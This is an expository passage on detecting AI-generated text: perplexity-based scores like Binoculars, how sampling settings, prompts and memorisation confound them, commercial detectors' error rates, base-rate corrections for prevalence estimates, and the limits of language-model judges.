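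The Binoculars score, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, introduced, uses the same two quantities but divides them:

B = L / μ

Hans and colleagues call −L/N the log-perplexity and −μ/N the log cross-perplexity. By default, the scoring model is Falcon-7B-Instruct and the alternatives come from its base version, Falcon-7B. The two models must share a tokenizer. Lower values of B indicate generated text, and the standard cut-off is 0.901.

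To see what the correction does, suppose one model is used in both roles and gives a token a probability of 0.25 in each of two contexts. In the first context, four tokens are equally likely. In the second, a different token has a probability of 0.75.

| | Four equally likely tokens | Another token at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the chosen token | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Expected surprisal | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
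| L − μ | 0 | −1.19 |
| L / μ | 1.00 | 2.47 |

Perplexity treats the two choices as equally surprising. The corrected scores count only the second as surprising, because there the writer passed over an obvious candidate. *DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) criticizes perplexity for the same reason, since what a token's probability means depends on how many reasonable choices there were.

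Researchers still use Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars as baselines. *SPADE* (2026), from November 2026, runs each with three different pairs of models.

### Results on newer models

Kempton and colleagues tested these scores on the human texts in RAID and on texts that five chat models wrote from the same kind of prompts. They used the first 200 tokens of each text. The AUROCs were:

| Scorer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
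|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Mean log-rank | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Binoculars | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Plain log-likelihood performs close to chance on text from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kempton and colleagues conclude that detection gets harder as developers reduce overconfidence. Detection gets clearly worse after GPT-3.5 in every row, but it doesn't decline steadily after GPT-4. Fast-DetectGPT does as well on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as on GPT-4, and Binoculars does slightly better on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4. The scoring model may also matter, since every row except Binoculars uses OPT-125M, which is tiny by current standards.

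Even if human text and a recent model's text show no perplexity gap, they aren't necessarily alike, because the other scores in the table differ between the same texts.

### The scoring model

Mitchell and colleagues tried all nine combinations of three generators and three scoring models. DetectGPT worked best when the generator scored its own text, and the two smaller models were better than the largest at scoring text from other generators. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.968 when Bao and colleagues replaced the generator with a fixed pair of other models. The score gap between human and machine-generated text is therefore likely to be wider when the generator is the scorer than when another model is.

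Changing the scoring model can reverse whether human or machine text scores higher. Hans and colleagues used cross-perplexity alone to separate human news articles from ChatGPT's. On the same texts and with the same formula, the AUROC was 0.85 with Falcon models and 0.26 with Llama models. An AUROC below 0.5 means the order is reversed. The full Binoculars ratio reached an AUROC of 1.00 with either family.

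Average surprisal per token isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models both assign a 600-character passage a total surprisal of 300 bits. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the averages are 3 and 2 bits per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.5 bits per character for both.

### The missing prompt

A generated text responds to a prompt that the scorer usually doesn't see. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, that combination of words was unlikely, so Falcon gave the answer a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above their averages for both human and machine text. Judged by perplexity alone, the text looked human. But the expected surprisal was high too, so the Binoculars score was 0.73, clearly on the machine side. This example was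 chosen to illustrate the problem and doesn't show how often the ratio solves it.

If people and models worked from a shared brief, the evaluator can put that brief in the scorer's context for both samples or for neither. Including it only for the generated texts would make them look more predictable than they are. Human texts from an archive usually have no brief, so the evaluator has to score both samples without one.

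Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, measured how far the context can move a score. They studied a measure that Xie and colleagues had proposed for estimating how much of an AI-assisted text comes from the person who wrote the prompt. If S is the text's total surprisal without the prompt and T its total surprisal with the prompt, the score is

φ = 1 − T/S

Suppose a text has a surprisal of 100 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) without the prompt and 40 nats with it. Then φ is 0.6, which Xie and colleagues interpret to mean that 60% of the text's information came from the person.

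In their audit, Amin and colleagues kept each document fixed and changed only how much of the prompt the scorer was given. When the scorer was also given a part of the prompt that the document repeated, φ for news items rose by an average of 0.32 to 0.51, depending on the model. It rose for all 300 news items with each of the seven models. On scientific abstracts, the average rise was 0.43 to 0.47. With Llama-3.1-8B as the scorer, the average φ for the same news documents went from 0.17 (mostly machine-written, according to the measure) to 0.68 (mostly human).

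As a placebo, the researchers showed the scorer different content in the same format. The matching content scored 16 to 29 points higher than the placebo, so familiarity with the format explains only part of the rise. The effect may be smaller with ordinary prompts or other scorers, because the researchers built these documents to test the measure and each model scored its own output.

An identity explains how a short passage can have such a large effect. Divide the text into passages, and let S_k and T_k be the surprisal of passage k without and with the prompt. Then

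φ = Σ (S_k − T_k) / S = Σ w_k · φ_k

where w_k = S_k / S is the passage's share of the total surprisal and φ_k = 1 − T_k / S_k is its own score. The overall score is therefore an average of the passages' scores, weighted by surprisal. A long or important passage counts for little if its wording is easy to predict.

In Amin and colleagues' example, the body of an article has a surprisal of 400 nats and a score of 0.40. The closing passage has a surprisal of 100 nats and a score of 0.95, because the prompt makes it almost certain. Weighted by surprisal, the whole document scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. The closing passage raises the score by 0.11, even if it is one line long.

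The Binoculars ratio can be split by passage in the same way. It is an average of the passages' ratios, weighted by each passage's share of the expected surprisal, so the least predictable stretches of a text count most.

The score φ also carries no information about who wrote the prompt. The prompt, text and score would be identical whether a person composed the prompt or pasted it from another model. Amin and colleagues prove that if the person's true contribution could be either c or 0, any method that uses only the prompt and the text must be wrong by at least c/2 in one of the two cases.

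### Sampling settings

A temperature of T changes a model's probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2.

In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) varied the sampling settings while keeping the generator and prompts the same. They took 2,000 English human texts from RAID, covering 11 domains, and used the base model Llama-3.2-3B to write a counterpart to each under 37 settings. They scored the texts with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, using the generator and its instruction-tuned version as the pair of models. Detection should have been easy because the detectors had access to the generator.

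| Texts | Average perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.32 | – | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.64 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.07 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.48 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.41 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Top-k 50 | 16.04 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 107.55 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

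At a temperature of 0.7, Binoculars separated human from generated text almost perfectly. At 1.1 it separated them almost as well but in the wrong order, scoring the generated text as more human than the human-written text in 98% of pairs. A repetition penalty of 1.05, which slightly reduces the probability of tokens already in the text, had nearly the same effect. These settings lead the generator to choose tokens to which the scoring model assigns low probability, so the actual surprisal exceeds the expected surprisal and the ratio goes up.

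An evaluator who sampled only at temperature 0.7 would correctly report that human text is less predictable than their samples from this model, and one who sampled only at 1.1 would correctly report the opposite. This reversal may be less common with chat models, which concentrate more probability on a few tokens.

A few extreme texts can distort an average perplexity. This is probably why the average is 16.04 for top-k 50 but only 9.63 for top-k 75, even though top-k 75 allows more unlikely tokens. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of 1,000, the average is 19.9. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10.5, which is much closer to the perplexity of most of the texts.

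The same outliers affect one of the study's conclusions. Dubois and his co-authors argue that perplexity is not the best predictor of how well a detector performs at a given setting, because its correlation with Binoculars' AUROC is only −0.46. That figure measures a straight-line relationship. The paper's appendix also reports a rank correlation of −0.94, which a few huge values can't distort.

### Memorised human text

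Some human texts appear so often in training data that a model can recite them. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous or published texts, including these:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Binoculars score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Excerpt from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 0.92 | Human |
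| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 1.01 | Human |

The last and the fourth are both Bob Dylan songs, but he never released "To Fall in Love with You". Converted to perplexities, their scores are about 27 and 3. Much of the difference plausibly comes from how widely the lyrics have circulated. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the *Cosmos* excerpt, whose log-perplexity isn't especially low.

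Hans and colleagues regard the result for the Constitution as consistent with what the score measures, which is how likely a similar language model would be to produce the text. A model can easily produce the Constitution. Their results for random token sequences, at the other extreme, support this reading. Although nobody would write these sequences, they scored about 1.35 on average, further into the human range than human writing, which averages about 1.

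Memorisation can also hide a real gap between two ordinary samples. Human texts from before 2022 have had years to enter the scorer's training data, but texts the evaluator has just generated can't be in it. The human sample may therefore look more predictable than equally original recent writing would. An evaluator can roughly estimate this effect by comparing older human texts with ones written after the scorer's training ended, provided they know that people wrote the recent ones.

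### When an average hides or reverses the difference

A text's mean surprisal depends on what kinds of tokens it contains as well as how predictable each kind is. In this invented example, the generated text is easier to predict in both categories, by the same 0.5 nats:

| | Human text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of names | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Surprisal of plain prose | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of names | 10% | 40% |
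| Overall mean | 2.75 | 3.0 |

The human mean is 0.1 × 5.0 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75, and the generated mean is 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 3.0. The generated text looks harder to predict overall, even though it is easier to predict both on names and on everything else. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. If names made up 25% of both texts, the human mean would be 3.125 and the generated mean would be 2.625, so the generated text would score 0.5 lower, as it does within each group.

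As with length, the share of names is a confounder only if the briefs set it. If the model added names that the briefs didn't call for, the evaluator should report the overall gap as well as the gaps within each category.

Kempton and colleagues looked for this problem in real text. They sorted tokens into 50 clusters by the scoring model's internal state just before each token, which represents the context. Overall, GPT-5.4's tokens had a slightly higher mean log-likelihood than human tokens (−3.05 against −3.22). In the largest cluster, the difference was much wider (−1.18 against −1.78). But in three of the ten largest clusters, human tokens had the higher mean. In one of these, the mean was −4.13 for human tokens and −4.65 for GPT-5.4's.

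This isn't strictly Simpson's paradox, because the clusters disagree and the overall order doesn't reverse. Kempton and colleagues say they use the term loosely, for any case where averaging over unlike contexts weakens a signal. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler form of the problem, in which stock phrases that people and models share dilute the difference in the other tokens. If 80% of the tokens show no difference and the other 20% differ by 0.5 nats, the means differ by only 0.1 nats.

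To correct for context, Kempton and colleagues trained small networks to estimate how likely each token's score would be in its context if a person had written the text, and how likely if the generator had. Adding up the logarithms of the ratios gives a new score for the text:

Λ = Σ log [ P(scoreᵢ | contextᵢ, human) / P(scoreᵢ | contextᵢ, machine) ]

For GPT-5.4, this raised the AUROC of plain surprisal from 0.56 to 0.92. Part of the gain may come from training on labelled examples, which the plain score doesn't use. Their detector based on *DMAP* gives a fairer comparison because it learns from labelled texts with or without the correction. The correction raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94, so context seems to matter a great deal.

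The correction has to be trained for particular generators, and it works less well on new types of text. In tests that held out one type at a time, corrected surprisal for GPT-5.4 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on familiar types and 0.84 on the held-out type. For most score comparisons, reporting separate averages for a few kinds of token is enough.

### Low perplexity and quality

Developers sometimes use a low perplexity as evidence that generated text is good. The two can go together. In an example from *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), a model learns from good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling error. Any clean story is more probable than any misspelt one. But there are so many ways to misspell a story that a typical sample contains ten errors, and the chance of a sample with none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰,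 which is the chance that every word is misspelt.)

A bad text can be more probable than any good one when the bad texts are all the same. Suppose 1% of the answers in a training set are blank and the other 99% are a million different good answers. The blank answer is about ten thousand times more probable than any one good answer.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida cite earlier papers on this tension, from 2021 and 2022, that treat the choice of sampling settings as a trade-off between quality and diversity. One has "probability–quality paradox" in its title. In their own examples, at a temperature of 0.5, where perplexity averaged 2.64, the model wrote a scientific abstract that repeated its own sentences and then started again from the prompt. At temperatures well above 1, it wrote nonsense. Human text had an average perplexity of 14.32, which lies between these extremes. Dubois and his colleagues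 didn't collect ratings from readers, so the study doesn't show which perplexity readers would prefer.

A perplexity close to the human average doesn't prove that text is good, so evaluators interested in quality need to measure it separately. A language-model judge isn't a fully independent check, because it may score predictable text higher.

### A re-scoring checklist

Before interpreting a likelihood gap, an evaluator can score the texts again under different conditions and see whether the gap survives.

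1. Record the scoring model's exact version, its tokenizer, the base of the logarithm and which direction means "more machine-like". Binoculars gives lower values to generated text, and the columns headed "PPL" in Hans and colleagues' table of famous texts contain log-perplexities.
2. Check that the code matches the formula. In the implementation that *CrisisFake* used, Binoculars' numerator covers only the scored tokens, while its denominator also includes other positions, such as special tokens. This could matter most for short texts.
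3. Score all the texts with at least one model from another family, preferably one unrelated to the generator. Use bits per character to compare the sizes of the gaps.
4. If both samples come from a shared brief, score them with and without it. Say in the results what the scorer saw.
5. Generate part of the sample again at other temperatures and top-p values. If the settings are unknown, as they often are for text from a chat product, limit the claim to that product at that time.
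6. Read the most predictable human texts and look for famous passages, quotations, legal wording and templates. Recalculate the gap without them.
7. Report surprisal separately for names, numbers, quotations and ordinary prose, and then recalculate the overall means with the same mix in both samples.
8. Find out which passages contribute most to the gap. If a few reference numbers or a list of citations account for it, the gap says little about the prose.
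9. Average the log-perplexities, not the perplexities, and show the spread across texts.

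## Turning detector scores into claims about a group of texts

A likelihood detector such as Binoculars applies a fixed formula to token probabilities, while a trained detector learns its rule from labelled human and generated texts. A trained detector can therefore respond to phrasing, punctuation and sentence structure as well as predictability. It can also respond to accidental differences between the human and generated texts it was trained on, such as leftover line breaks.

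Commercial detectors usually run on the vendor's servers, where customers can't inspect the model and the vendor can replace it at any time. They also report results differently. GPTZero gives separate probabilities that a text is entirely human, entirely AI-generated or a combination. Pangram scores a document in segments and labels it "mixed" when some segments score as human and others as generated. An evaluator has to decide whether "mixed" texts count as flagged before reporting the share of flagged texts.

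### Scores, probabilities and base rates

In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane ran a passage from her 2019 book through a detector, which classified it as machine-written with 98.7% confidence, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026).

A detector's score can be read as the probability that a text is generated only if the detector is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the texts that score around 0.9 are generated. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors. One of them, an open-source detector that OpenAI trained on output from GPT-2, was badly calibrated. It gave a score of at least 0.9 to 95% of the passages by GPT-4.1 and to 90% of the human ones. In an equal mix of the two, a text with such a score would have about a 52% chance of being generated.

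Even a calibrated score applies only to a particular mix of texts. Suppose a detector calibrated on a collection that is half human and half generated gives a text a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it was generated. In a collection where only 5% of texts are generated, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so a text with the same score has odds of 9 × 1/19, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

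The same reasoning applies to flags. Let TPR be the true positive rate (the share of generated texts that the detector flags), FPR the false positive rate, and p the base rate, which is the share of all the texts that are generated. Then

P(generated | flagged) = p·TPR / ( p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR )

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a flagged text has a 99% chance of being generated if half the texts are generated. The chance falls to 91% if 10% of the texts are generated, and to 48% if 1% are.

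Editors and clients work with very different base rates. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily stopped accepting them. If all the extra stories were generated, the detector in this example would flag 990 generated stories and 11 human ones each month. If a client receives 100 samples from professional writers and one is generated, the client should expect about one correct flag and one false one.

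The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that she lost a book proposal after several detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. The client confirmed screening the sample but attributed the decision to experience and fit. *Clarkesworld*'s editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, though he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. His rule is that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation", which would at least reduce the harm to the 11 human writers.

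### Why evaluations of detectors disagree

Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote counterparts of similar length. For each genre, the researchers set each detector's cut-off to maximise TPR − FPR on these same passages. The error rates varied by genre and generator within these ranges:

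| | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts flagged: news, blogs, novels, résumés | 0–1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–0.1% | 53–78% |
| Human texts flagged: reviews | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% | 0.5–0.8% | 31–52% |
| Human texts flagged: under 50 words | 0–3.3% | – | 0–2.5% | 29–49% |
| Generated texts missed: news, blogs, novels, résumés | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% | 0–1.0% | 1–29% |
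| Generated texts missed: reviews | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.0% | 17–51% |
| Generated texts missed: under 50 words | 0–44% | – | 0–22% | 0–44% |

The commercial detectors all did well on the longer passages. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the texts under 50 words, so the researchers left it out of the short-passage test. The worst miss rates in that test were on news passages, but there seem to have been only nine of these per generator, so a 44% miss rate is probably four misses.

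These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the correct answers. OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 with a cut-off of 0.5 for every genre, but less than 5% in each genre with the fitted cut-offs. The human passages also came from well-known public collections, which the vendors could have used to train their detectors.

A cut-off of 0.5 means something different for each detector, so Jabarian and Imas also compare them at a policy cap. The evaluator decides on the highest acceptable false positive rate, adjusts each detector's cut-off to stay within it, and then compares how much generated text each one misses:

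| Highest false positive rate allowed | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.8–23% | 0.1–0.4% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.4–14% | 0.1–0.3% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0.2–2.9% | 0–0.8% | 0–0.1% | 97–98% |

GPTZero is useless in the first row and very good in the second. It flagged 0.71% of the human passages, or about 14, at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages probably scored at or near the maximum. A cap of 0.5% allows only nine flagged human passages, and the only cut-off that met it flagged nothing. A cap of 0.75% would have given the same result as 1%. The sample is too small to test very strict caps, since a single passage is 0.05% of it. At a nominal cap of 0.01%, Pangram's actual rate was 0.05%.

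Stowe and Patil reached a much less favourable conclusion about their 15 open detector variants. Besides their main test sets, they scored three collections of purely human text: short stories, student essays and social media profiles. No variant both recognised more than 80% of these texts as human and caught more than 80% of the generated texts in the main sets. Binoculars recognised 96% of the human texts and caught 50% of the generated ones, while one version of a trained detector called DeTeCtive recognised 65% and caught 93%. The two studies are compatible, because Stowe and Patil excluded commercial detectors and the only open detector in the other study also did badly.

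Detector accuracy also varied widely with the kind of text. One version of the detector Zippy correctly recognised 95% of the stories but only 34% of the student essays. All 15 detector variants had an AUROC of 0.60 or less on at least one of the seven main test sets. Changing the cut-off could also change a detector's ranking. At a cut-off of 0.5, Binoculars ranked about 11th of 15 for the share of generated text caught and near the top for precision. With a cut-off that made its false-positive and false-negative rates equal, it ranked first for the share caught and about 12th for precision.

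Studies can also disagree because they classify edited text differently. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract to improve the prose, and also wrote a new one from the body of the article. With a cut-off of 0.5, two commercial detectors flagged these shares:

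| | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Model's rewrite of the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Pangram flagged 80% of the recent rewritten abstracts. Karr and colleagues report this both as a detection rate, counting the abstracts as machine text, and as a false positive rate, counting them as the author's own work with permitted help. The rewriting prompt required at least some changes and wasn't limited to grammar, so the results may not apply to lighter corrections. Visokay and colleagues found that detectors also differ on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

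Some of the recent authors may have used a model, so the 14.9% in the first row isn't a false positive rate. Under Pangram, the share flagged ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues connect this to vocabulary, since scores rose with the proportion of long and academic words. But they calculated that correlation on originals and rewrites together, so it may partly reflect the model's own vocabulary. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so the field's traditional style can't be the main reason for its high share. Greater use of models in theology is more plausible, unless theologians' own style has changed a lot since 2015.

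### From the flagged share to the true share

A flagged share mixes generated texts that the detector caught with human texts that it flagged by mistake. If q is the flagged share and p the true share of generated texts, then

q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

Expanding the right-hand side gives q = FPR + p·(TPR − FPR), and so

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

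Suppose a detector flags 8% of the texts in group A and 3% of those in group B. The detector catches 90% of generated texts in both groups, and the evaluator at first assumes a false positive rate of 1% for both. The evaluator then learns that the detector flags 6% of human texts in group A's genre.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
| Estimate with an FPR of 1% for both | 7.9% | 2.2% | 5.6 points |
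| Estimate with an FPR of 6% for A | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.1 points |

For group A, the last row is (0.08 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06) = 0.024. Almost all of the difference in flagged shares came from the difference in genre. We could not have found this by assuming the same error rates for both groups, because the correction would then only divide the original gap by TPR − FPR, which makes it slightly wider.

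The two groups now have almost the same estimated share of generated text, but about 27% of the flagged texts in A are generated, compared with 67% in B. An editor who treated all flags alike would wrongly suspect many more people in A than in B.

Genres can differ this much in practice. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review, survey and position papers in computer science, citing a high prevalence of generated content. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested whether review papers, including surveys and position papers, contained more of it than other papers. One of its two methods was α, the word-frequency estimate from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, α attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to language models. Pangram flagged none of the papers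 from those years.

After correcting for those rates, Elazar and Antoniak estimated that 21.4% of the review papers and 14.0% of the other papers from 2023 to 2025 were generated. If the method missed nothing, the uncorrected figures would have been about 32% and 16%, so the correction would have cut the gap by more than half. Pangram also flagged a larger share of review papers than of other papers in 2025 (43.3% versus 23.3%). But review papers are much rarer, so generated papers of other kinds outnumbered generated review papers by almost six to one. The evidence supports the claim about shares, but it's less clear that it justifies the policy.

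#### The true positive rate also matters

The data from Karr and colleagues show how much the estimate depends on what kind of machine text the evaluator has in mind. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013–15, so the false positive rate is about zero and the formula reduces to q / TPR. If the recent authors had models write their abstracts from scratch, the overall estimates are 15% with Pangram and 10% with GPTZero. If they had models rewrite their own drafts, the results are much closer:

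| Field, 2023–25 | Pangram: flagged | Pangram: estimate | GPTZero: flagged | GPTZero: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 3% | 1.1% | 2% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 14% | 6.0% | 17% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 28% | 15.2% | 28% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 29% | 15.2% | 26% |
| All | 14.9% | 19% | 8.9% | 18% |

Most of the detectors' apparent disagreement about how common AI use was disappears if GPTZero detects fewer edited texts. This is consistent with most of the flagged authors having used a model for editing, although other mixtures of editing and generation might fit as well. The overall level of AI use is less certain because some of the recent abstracts had probably been through a model already, which makes their rewrites easier to detect. With the lower detection rates from the 2013–15 abstracts, the two estimates are 23% and 24%.

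Testing a detector on its own training data causes a similar error. Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model caught 90% of fully generated English text across their test collections, but only 73% after they removed the collection the model had been trained on. Using the higher figure would have made their prevalence estimates about 20% too low.

Estimating the false positive rate takes a large sample of human text, especially when few of the texts in the group are generated. If a detector flags 3 of 300 human texts, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Group B's estimate could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.1%. With 30 flags in 3,000 human texts, group B's range would narrow to about 1.8% to 2.6%. An estimate below zero means the detector flagged fewer texts than expected from the assumed false positive rate alone. That rate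 is probably too high for the group, unless the difference is due to chance.

### Measuring false positives on text from before late 2022

The most direct way to get a false positive rate for a genre is to score texts of that genre from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hardly any of them are generated, so nearly every flag is a mistake. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) scored 2,965 English articles from before March 2022 and 2,909 that editors created in August 2024. They set the cut-offs of GPTZero and Binoculars to flag about 1% of the older articles.

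The two detectors flagged 156 and 96 of the new articles, and together they flagged 207 different articles. Brooks and colleagues subtracted the 1% baseline false positive rate (FPR) from GPTZero's 5.36% and reported that at least 4.36% of the articles were machine-generated. This is a lower bound because, if q is the share flagged, p is the share that is machine-generated and TPR is the true positive rate, then q − FPR equals p·(TPR − FPR), which cannot exceed p. They didn't try to estimate the true positive rate, since nobody knows how Wikipedia's editors use models.

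The overlap between the detectors is further evidence that something changed. Both flagged the same 45 new articles, when chance would produce about five. They shared no flags among the older articles, but this is weaker evidence because they flagged only 39 and 31 of those, so chance would produce fewer than one. Agreement is also weaker evidence when detectors have a common developer. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram's commercial model out of their estimates because it tended to miss the same generated texts as the open one.

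That study of the web also shows why a benchmark can't replace a baseline from the population being studied. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model's cut-off to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from 2019 to 2021, the model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. The commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so machine-generated text from those years can't explain the result.

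Such error rates can reverse a comparison. For August 2026, the study estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages and 20.2% of bilingual pages contained AI text. If the open model detects 73% of these pages in both groups and wrongly flags other pages at the old rates, it would flag about 27% of all English-only pages and 37% of all bilingual ones.

Some prevalence studies rely on published error rates instead. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The team, which includes employees of Pangram's developer, didn't correct these percentages, because the developer reports a false positive rate of 0.001% on news and Jabarian and Imas found 0.08%. But the 0.08% rate comes from only 300 human news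 articles, too few to rule out a rate of 1%.

A false-positive rate of 1% would hardly affect the overall figure of 9.1%. It matters more for newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, where Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles, because more than half of those flags could then be mistakes. Russell and colleagues have some evidence that the rate is lower than 1%. They followed a set of reporters over time, and Pangram flagged almost none of the reporters' work from before 2023 but over 40% of it in 2025.

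Pangram flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages. Machine translation probably doesn't explain the difference, because the scores of 300 English articles fell on average when they were machine-translated into 12 languages. On Wikipedia, however, Binoculars flagged 57 Italian articles that a single contributor had translated from French. Flags like these may reflect a change in how people translate, and one busy contributor can noticeably raise the share of flagged articles in a whole group.

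#### When human writing changes

A baseline from before late 2022 gives the false positive rate for human writing of that time. If human writing has changed since then, the current rate may be higher or lower. McGraw, for example, now avoids certain words and has given up the em dash because she fears being accused again. Other people may have picked up phrases from the generated text they read. Topics change too, and a detector may make more mistakes on a subject that hardly existed in 2021.

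Older texts can also differ from new ones in ways that affect detector scores but have nothing to do with AI use. Old Wikipedia articles have had years of editing, and Brooks and colleagues found that articles with more edits had slightly higher AI scores. The models behind Binoculars had also trained on Wikipedia, which can make old articles more predictable to them. Both effects would make the baseline too high and the estimate of new AI text too low. Changes in length can make the estimate too high. The share of web pages with at least 300 words rose from 49% to 54% between 2019 and 2026, and detectors catch more of the generated text in longer pages, so the flagged share could rise even if AI use didn't.

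Comparing how two groups change over time removes any drift that affects both equally. If the share of texts flagged by the detector has risen since late 2022 from 6% to 8% in group A and from 1% to 3% in group B, the equal rises suggest a similar increase in generated text. But if A's human style alone has changed enough to raise its false positive rate from 6% to 7%, its estimated share of generated text falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, about half of B's. It's impossible to detect such a change from the older texts. Visokay and colleagues allow for it by letting the error rates in their model shift after 2021, and they include the uncertainty about those rates in the intervals around their estimates.

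## Rating quality with a language-model judge

Researchers usually validate a language-model judge by checking that its ratings agree with people's on a sample of model outputs. A judge that passes this test can still be badly wrong when the comparison includes human texts.

### Where judges and readers disagree

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 200 short stories. Reddit users had written 100 of them in response to writing prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 each in response to other prompts from the same forum. Readers and a judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. These are five of the 11:

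| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: generated | Judge: human stories | Judge: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The readers' ratings differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), and favoured the generated stories on both. The judge rated the generated stories significantly higher on all 11.

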